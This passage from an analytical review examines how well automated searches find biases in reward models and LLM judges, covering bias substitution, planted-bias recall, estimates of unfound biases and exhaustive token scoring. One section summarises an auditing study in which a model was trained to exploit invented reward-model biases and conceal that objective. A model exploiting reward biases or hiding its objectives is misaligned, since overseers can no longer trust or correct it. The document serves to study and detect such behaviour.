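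A gain of one point is also small compared with an unexplained difference within the paper. The untrained Mistral judge had an error rate of 34.7% on the original RewardBench pairs in the experiment on answer length, but 14.3% in this one. The two experiments presumably used different set-ups, which evidently affected the error rate far more than the retraining did.

The experiment doesn't show that the new biases caused the gains either. Lai and colleagues didn't train a judge on answers rewritten to show only the seven biases they started with, or on answers rewritten with no bias in mind. Either kind of training might have improved the judge just as much.

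### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A correction can succeed on its own terms and still leave the trained model worse off. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same Skywork-V2 family that Wang and colleagues had searched. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

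corrected score = r(q, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

They used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" incurs a penalty of about 0.8 points. The table compares the results for λ = 0 and λ = 8.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
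| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its sycophancy and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which the correction reduces one bias and training then exploits another that is correlated with it.

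A simple model shows how this can happen. Training of this kind usually rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result gives each answer the probability

p(y | q) ∝ p₀(y | q) × exp( r(q, y) / β ),

where p₀ is the starting model and β sets how strongly the training penalises change. Suppose that length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's answers, and a correlation of −0.5 because confident answers tend to be shorter. Let the reward model add a points per unit of length and b points per unit of confidence. If both features follow a normal distribution and β is 1, the averages change by

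length: a − 0.5b
confidence: b − 0.5a.

| Effect of length on the score (a) | Effect of confidence (b) | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

In the first row, the reward for length holds confidence down, because longer answers tend to be less confident. Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, and penalising length triples it, although the reward for confidence never changes. If longer answers tended to be more confident, correcting one bias would weaken both.

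The outcome therefore depends on both the reward model and the model in training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting models for which the same reward model and correction give identical results on the fixed set but different outcomes after training.

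Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can tell these cases apart by comparing the answers produced under the reward model before and after the correction, if the tester measures the answers' true quality and every other feature that might have changed. In practice, they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting models. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting biases reports all the evidence needed to show that a correction succeeded.

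One of their own checks shows how a fixed test can mislead. An existing method for removing length bias reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, four recent reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The second result is the relevant one because training compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

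The same objection applies to the corrections built on automated searches. Lai and colleagues and He and colleagues measured their retrained evaluators on fixed benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues did the same with the five reward models they edited. Their results show that the evaluators got more of those comparisons right, but not how a model trained against them would behave.

The training experiment used only one small model and one reward model, and stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of this drop may have come directly from the shorter answers, which gave the model less room to work out the right answer.

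### Whether a trained model would learn these biases

Wang and colleagues concede that a model trained against Skywork might never learn some of the biases they found. Training can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and it might never write one with triple spaces. In theory, by contrast, the formula for the ideal result multiplies the probability of any answer, however rare, by a factor that grows with its score.

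Some less striking attributes are more likely to matter in training. The claim to learn continuously appeared in 10.2% of the answers about consciousness, and praise for vigilance appeared in 33.1% of those about conspiracy theories. If a model wrote eight answers to a prompt at those rates, the chance that at least one would have the attribute is 58% for the claim and 96% for the praise. Training could then favour those answers. The rates come from six older open models, so a developer would need to measure them again for the model being trained.

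Even a common attribute may not spread during training. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, which should make a model trained on them more confident. But when Lamparth and colleagues trained their model for 600 steps without a length penalty, its stated confidence did not change.

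## What a search shows about the biases it did not find

After a search, a developer will want to know what share of the target's biases it found. Counting can't answer this, because the total depends on how finely someone divides attributes. Suppose a target rewards invented details of every kind, and a search finds only its bias toward unsourced quotations. If all invented detail counts as one bias, the search has found it, at least in part, but if invented dates, statistics, quotations and search results count as separate biases, it has found one of four.

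Published counts depend on the same choice. The 48 biases that Lai and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-1.5B include "action" (a preference for acting over waiting), "actionable" (a preference for specific steps over general advice) and "actionability" (a preference for answers that offer to do things the assistant can't). The third is clearly a separate bias, but the first two could easily be one. Another five entries (specificity, elaboration, complexity, falsifiability and irrelevant information) all describe a preference for detailed answers. Merging those five into one, and action with actionable, would cut the list from 48 to 43. After filtering and merging theirs, He and colleagues were left with only six biases.

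One way to avoid counting is to measure how well the listed attributes predict the target's choices. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extract recurring concepts from numerical representations of more than 27,000 pairs of responses, without a list of suspected biases, and test how well these concepts predict LLM judges' verdicts. Splitting one concept into four that cover the same answers would increase the count with little effect on accuracy. But a list can predict verdicts accurately and still be incomplete. A preference that decides one comparison in a thousand can add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the accuracy, even if it favours dangerous advice.

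### Planted biases

A more direct test is to build known biases into an evaluator and see how many the search finds. Wang and colleagues did this for the first step of their search, in which an LLM proposes candidates. They planted three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", markdown section headings, and lists. One reward model played both the target and the reference judge:

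target's score = r(q, y) + b × A(y) + noise
reference score = r(q, y) − b × A(y) + noise.

Here A(y) is 1 if the answer has the planted attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the size of the planted bias. The noise is a random number that stands in for all the other preferences an evaluator might have. Wang and colleagues ran ten trials under each condition.

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues planted a preference for openings like "Sure" and added increasing amounts of noise to the scores. The LLM still proposed the right attribute when the noise was far greater than the planted bias. Scores that noisy contain almost no information about the target's preferences, so the LLM's proposals must come mainly from the answers themselves, where an opening "Sure" is easy to spot. Wang and colleagues suggest that the LLM isn't strictly proposing attributes that separate high-scoring answers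 from low-scoring ones. Recall could be much lower for a less obvious attribute. A useful control would shuffle the scores at random. If the LLM proposed the planted attribute in eight of ten trials with the real scores and seven of ten with shuffled ones, the scores would have contributed very little.

The second experiment varied how many of the sampled answers had the attribute. Recall was highest when many of the answers had it and many didn't, and it fell as the proportion approached 0% or 100%. The shape of the curve is uncertain because ten trials give wide margins of error. For example, eight successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from 49% to 94%.

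A rare attribute may not appear in any of the sampled answers, which explains the drop for rare attributes. If a share p of ordinary answers has an attribute, the chance that at least one of n sampled answers has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of answers with the attribute | Chance of at least one in 400 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 33% | About 3,000 |
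| 0.01% | 4% | About 30,000 |

An attribute found in one answer in a thousand would be missing from most sets of 400 answers. Even if it appeared once, the LLM would still have to pick it out from everything else in that answer. Later rounds can reach some attributes that the samples lack, as happened with triple spaces, but only if a related attribute turns up first. During training, a model that wrote a million answers would produce about 1,000 with the rare attribute.

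If nearly every sampled answer has headings, comparing the answers to one prompt can't reveal that the target rewards headings. Wang and colleagues conclude from their recall results that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases. The experiments support this for obvious attributes, but recall fell for attributes that appear in almost every answer, and those are pervasive.

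The experiments also leave out the selection rounds, validation and final test that a proposed attribute must still pass. If each correct proposal had an 80% chance of passing each stage, only about half would reach the final list (0.8³ = 0.51). The reference score also falls by b whenever the target's score rises by b, so the two scores always disagree about the planted attribute. The experiments therefore can't show how many biases a search misses because the reference judge shares them.

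### A test with 52 invented biases

A harder test would plant many unfamiliar biases and keep them secret from the searchers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes an experiment at Anthropic that came close to this. The researchers invented 52 biases of reward models. For example, recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and Python code scores higher if its variable names ignore the language's usual style. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that presented these biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five.

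Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to explain the model's odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the biases. The three teams with access to the training data all succeeded, and one researcher found the key documents in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

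These results don't directly give a recall rate for the automated searches. The planted biases were habits of a model that writes answers, while the searches look for preferences in models that grade them. The successful teams also found documents that described the biases, which made the rest of the list easy to get. The fourth team worked more like an automated search, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. But Marks and colleagues had trained their model not to reveal its objective, and the team had no numerical scores like those available when searching a reward model.

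The design would still suit a test of evaluators, and much of the material is available. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. To select training examples, they had a language model check each answer for the planted biases and based the reward on how many it exploited. A tester could add the same count to the score of an ordinary reward model:

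new score = r(q, y) + b × (number of planted biases that y exploits).

This extends Wang and colleagues' method from planting one bias at a time to planting dozens. Running a complete search on the new scores, from the first proposals to the final test, would measure the search's recall, the fraction of the planted biases it finds. The tester would need to invent new biases, because the original 52 are public and the LLM that proposes candidates may have read about them.

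The tester should also record which biases the search's prompts could have revealed. Marks and colleagues calculated how often their model exploited each bias as a share of the answers to which the bias could apply, so they counted only recipes when measuring the preference for chocolate. The same distinction would separate two kinds of failure in a search. A search that used no cooking prompts could not have found the preference for chocolate, while one that tested hundreds of recipes and missed it has a problem with its proposals.

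Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside their model and found one feature that was active across many of the planted biases, including needless decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. A search of a model's internals might therefore find many biases at once. But this model had learned all its biases from the same set of documents. A reward model that picked up unrelated quirks from preference data might have no common feature.

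### When a list stops growing

Lai and colleagues interpret the slowing growth of their lists as a sign that discoverable biases are gradually running out, and they take this as evidence that BiasScope is reliable.

A search may stop finding new biases because the target has no more, or because the teacher cannot generate more candidates from the material it is given. Every round uses the same teacher and prompts, so the levelling off fits both explanations. Changing the material helps to tell them apart, and Lai and colleagues did this by running the search on growing shares of RM-Bench. The table gives the number of biases they confirmed at each step.

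| Judge | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 18 | 20 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 18 | 18 | 22 |

A flat stretch in these counts is clearly weak evidence that the search is finished. The third quarter of the data added only two, one and no biases to the three lists, but the final quarter added seven for Mistral and four for Qwen. Some of these additions may be false finds.

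A different teacher can also find more biases. In the search on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B found three times as many as GPT-OSS-20B did, and a developer could not have known this from the results with GPT-OSS-20B alone.

Removing duplicates can also flatten the curve. BiasScope drops a candidate if the teacher model classifies it as a match for any bias already in the library. Suppose the teacher wrongly matches two different biases in 3% of comparisons. With seven biases in the library, the search would wrongly drop 1 − 0.97⁷, or 19%, of new biases. With 20, it would drop 46%. Later rounds would add fewer biases even if the teacher kept identifying new ones at the same rate.

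### Topics and seeds that gave nothing

On 13 of their 20 topics, Wang and colleagues found no attribute that reached the final test. They don't claim that the reward model is unbiased on those topics, and they say they have probably not exhausted the search space. Their results for triple spaces show that the search missed biases on some of the 13.

Triple spaces clearly raised the score on 11 topics, and the search had found nothing on at least five of them, including medical advice. Only seven topics had produced candidates for the final test, and triple spaces lowered the score on one of those, Python debugging, so at most six of the 11 can be among the seven.

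The search proposed 320 candidates for each topic, so it would probably have found a strong preference for an attribute that was common in the samples, easy to describe and unpopular with the reference judge. An empty result is therefore some evidence against such a preference, but much weaker evidence against one that fails any of those conditions.

BiasScope also found almost no biases about social groups when it started from a library of social biases. It returned 12 biases for Qwen2.5-7B, 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and 21 for Mistral-7B. Most concerned how an answer explains or presents something, such as complexity, completeness or familiarity, and a few concerned morality.

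Two features of the search weaken Lai and colleagues' conclusion that social biases have little effect on the judges. BiasScope couldn't report its own seed biases as discoveries, and it normally confirms candidates on JudgeBench, where tasks such as comparing two sorting algorithms give a judge few chances to show that it favours certain names. The result does suggest that these judges' mistakes on such questions seldom have an obvious social cause. Testing how the judges treat people would require keeping an answer fixed and changing only a name or a detail about its author, as *The Judge Who Never Admits* did.

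### What more rounds would not reach

A search would miss some biases even if it ran for many more rounds. These include preferences that the target and the reference judge share, and biases that appear only on prompts the search never uses. For example, none of Wang and colleagues' 20 topics is specifically about cooking, so their search could find a preference for chocolate in recipes only if some of the how-to questions happened to ask for recipes.

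The searches also test one attribute at a time, and some preferences may depend on a combination. The effect of combining attributes A and B, beyond their separate effects, is

r(both) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither).

Suppose an answer scores 2.0 as it stands, 2.0 with a fake citation, 2.0 with a confident tone and 4.0 with both. Testing either attribute alone on this answer would show no effect, even though together they add two points. If 5% of ordinary answers already sound confident, adding a fake citation to every ordinary answer would raise the average score by only 0.1, which a search would probably miss.

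Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. A list of 100 attributes has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing each on 32 prompts would take 158,400 tests for the pairs alone, compared with 3,200 for the single attributes. One of SANE's requirements, subadditivity, concerns combined changes, but SANE's agent still has to choose which changes to combine.

Other features are hard to put into words. Fein and colleagues found that reward models weakly favour the writing style of particular language models. A reader may recognise such a style without being able to describe it, and a rewriter can't reliably add it from a one-sentence description. Properties that vary by degree, such as average sentence length, are also hard to capture in a search that marks each attribute as present or absent.

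### Estimating what remains

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Each input is like a captured animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code and whether the program crashes.

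The simplest of these methods needs two searches of the same target. Suppose the first finds 20 biases, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second search found half of the biases on the first list. If it also found half of all the target's biases, then its 15 are half of the total:

total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together, the two lists contain 25 different biases, so about five would remain unfound. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists mark the animals in one catch, release them and count how many turn up in the next. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) considers using the method to estimate how many AI agent actions are missing from logs, and sets out six conditions for applying it.

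The Good–Turing estimate answers a different question, namely how likely the next find is to be new. It equals the share of finds that have occurred exactly once. In the example, 10 biases are only on the first list and five only on the second, so 15 of the 35 finds occurred once:

chance that the next find is new ≈ 15 / 35 ≈ 43%.

The reasoning is that if many biases have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all.

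Böhme applied the Good–Turing estimate to the fuzzer AFL while it tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen below one in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one.

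Bias searches produce far fewer finds, which makes their estimates much less certain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known guarantee for Good–Turing. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N independent finds differs from the true chance by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √( ln(4/γ) / N ).

With 35 finds and 95% confidence, the margin is 88 percentage points, so the guarantee is consistent with any value from 0% to 100%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 10,000 finds. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual error is usually smaller. However, the finds in the example aren't independent, because each search lists a bias only once.

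The estimate of 30 biases is also fragile. Böhme estimates the total number of paths with a formula called Chao1. It uses the number of species seen so far (S), the number seen once (f₁), the number seen twice (f₂) and the number of samples (n). Applied to the 35 finds, it gives

S + (n − 1)/n × f₁² / (2f₂) = 25 + (34/35) × 15² / (2 × 10) ≈ 36.

The same two lists therefore give an estimated total of 30 or 36, depending on the formula. The rule for matching biases affects the estimate more. The capture–recapture estimate rises to 50 under a strict rule that accepts only six of the 10 matches, and falls to 25 under a lenient rule that finds 12.

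False positives usually inflate the estimate. Suppose five biases on each list were there by chance, and none of them appeared on both lists. The lists would then contain 15 and 10 real biases, with 10 in common, and the estimated total would be 15 instead of 30.

### Searches with the same blind spots

Capture–recapture underestimates the total number of biases when both searches draw candidates from the same source. Suppose the target has 100 biases, but the LLM that proposes candidates can propose only 30 of them. If two searches find 20 and 15 of those 30 at random, they will have about 10 in common, and the estimate will be about 30, which is the number the LLM can propose and leaves out the target's other 70 biases.

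The same thing happens if some biases are merely harder to find than others. Suppose 20 of the target's 100 biases are obvious and have an 80% chance of turning up in any search, while the other 80 have a 5% chance. Each search will find about 20 biases (16 obvious ones and four others). The number in common will be about

20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.05² = 13,

which gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. The two lists overlap so much because both searches find the obvious biases, and the estimate treats the overlap as a sign that little is left.

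Böhme states the equivalent limit for fuzzing, that all the statistical claims apply only to inputs AFL can generate. Forecasts can fail even within that limit. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The method predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within about a percentage point. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL adapting its inputs to earlier results. A bias search that varies its best candidates adapts similarly, so it could also advance suddenly after a quiet period.

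Comparing searches that work differently should give a more realistic estimate of the total number of biases. One search could draw candidates from high-scoring answers, as Wang and colleagues do, and another could draw them from the concepts that Wedgwood and colleagues extract or from the evaluator's specification. But the estimate would be too high if each search mostly found biases that the other couldn't find. If lists of 20 and 15 biases had only three in common, the estimated total would be 100, whatever the true number.

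The comparison is useful even without the formula. If a second search finds eight serious biases that the first one missed, the first was far from complete, and the developer has eight more problems to fix.

### A limit for one named bias

Once someone has named a bias, a test can put an upper limit on how often it occurs. Suppose a tester tries n randomly chosen prompts and the target never makes the mistake. If the true rate of the mistake is p, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n. The limit is 1% for 300 prompts and about 0.5% for 620, the number of pairs in JudgeBench. For the 32 prompts in one of Wang and colleagues' later rounds, it is about 9%.

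The limit applies only to the kinds of prompts and edits that the tester used. It may also be too weak for an evaluator in heavy use, since a 1% rate allows 10,000 mistakes in a million comparisons. To get the same limit for each of 50 biases, with 95% confidence in all 50 at once, the tester needs more than twice as many prompts per bias, because each limit becomes ln(50/0.05)/n, or about 6.9/n.

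LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts at random, so they may never get through 300 prompts without an apparent failure. The method suits reward models better. The tester can, for example, count a failure whenever the edit raises the score by more than half a point.

None of this sets an upper limit on biases that nobody has named. The chance that one of them affects a user may matter more than how many there are, and that chance doesn't change if someone splits one bias into four, as the count would. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem for software.

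### Scoring every possible answer

A search can be complete if the space is small enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There are about 128,000 such answers for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma, including parts of words, emoji and fragments of code.

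Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked words such as "love", "wonder" and "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, near the top. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. At the bottom, the Gemma model had mostly violent words and slurs, while the Llama model had mostly fragments of code.

Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training the models to reject harmful answers, because such words appear disproportionately in the rejected examples. BiasScope reported nothing like this in its experiment with social biases. The two studies don't contradict each other, since BiasScope tested LLM judges rather than reward models. But scoring every token could reveal the pattern even if nobody had proposed it and the words never appeared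 in a sampled answer.

The rankings also showed that the models tended to give more common words higher scores. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of the effect, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. The preference remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt, in two when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in eight when it asked for the worst. An LLM that compared a handful of answers would be unlikely to suggest word frequency as an attribute.

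The method tries every possible answer only for one-token answers to the prompts that Christian and colleagues chose. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers. At 1,000 answers a second, scoring them all would take about six months, and scoring every three-token answer more than 66,000 years. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method that looks for extreme scores without trying every possibility. Even with a complete ranking, someone still has to work out which scores are mistakes and what the mistakes have in common. The researchers found the preference for common words because they thought to compare the scores with a table of word frequencies.
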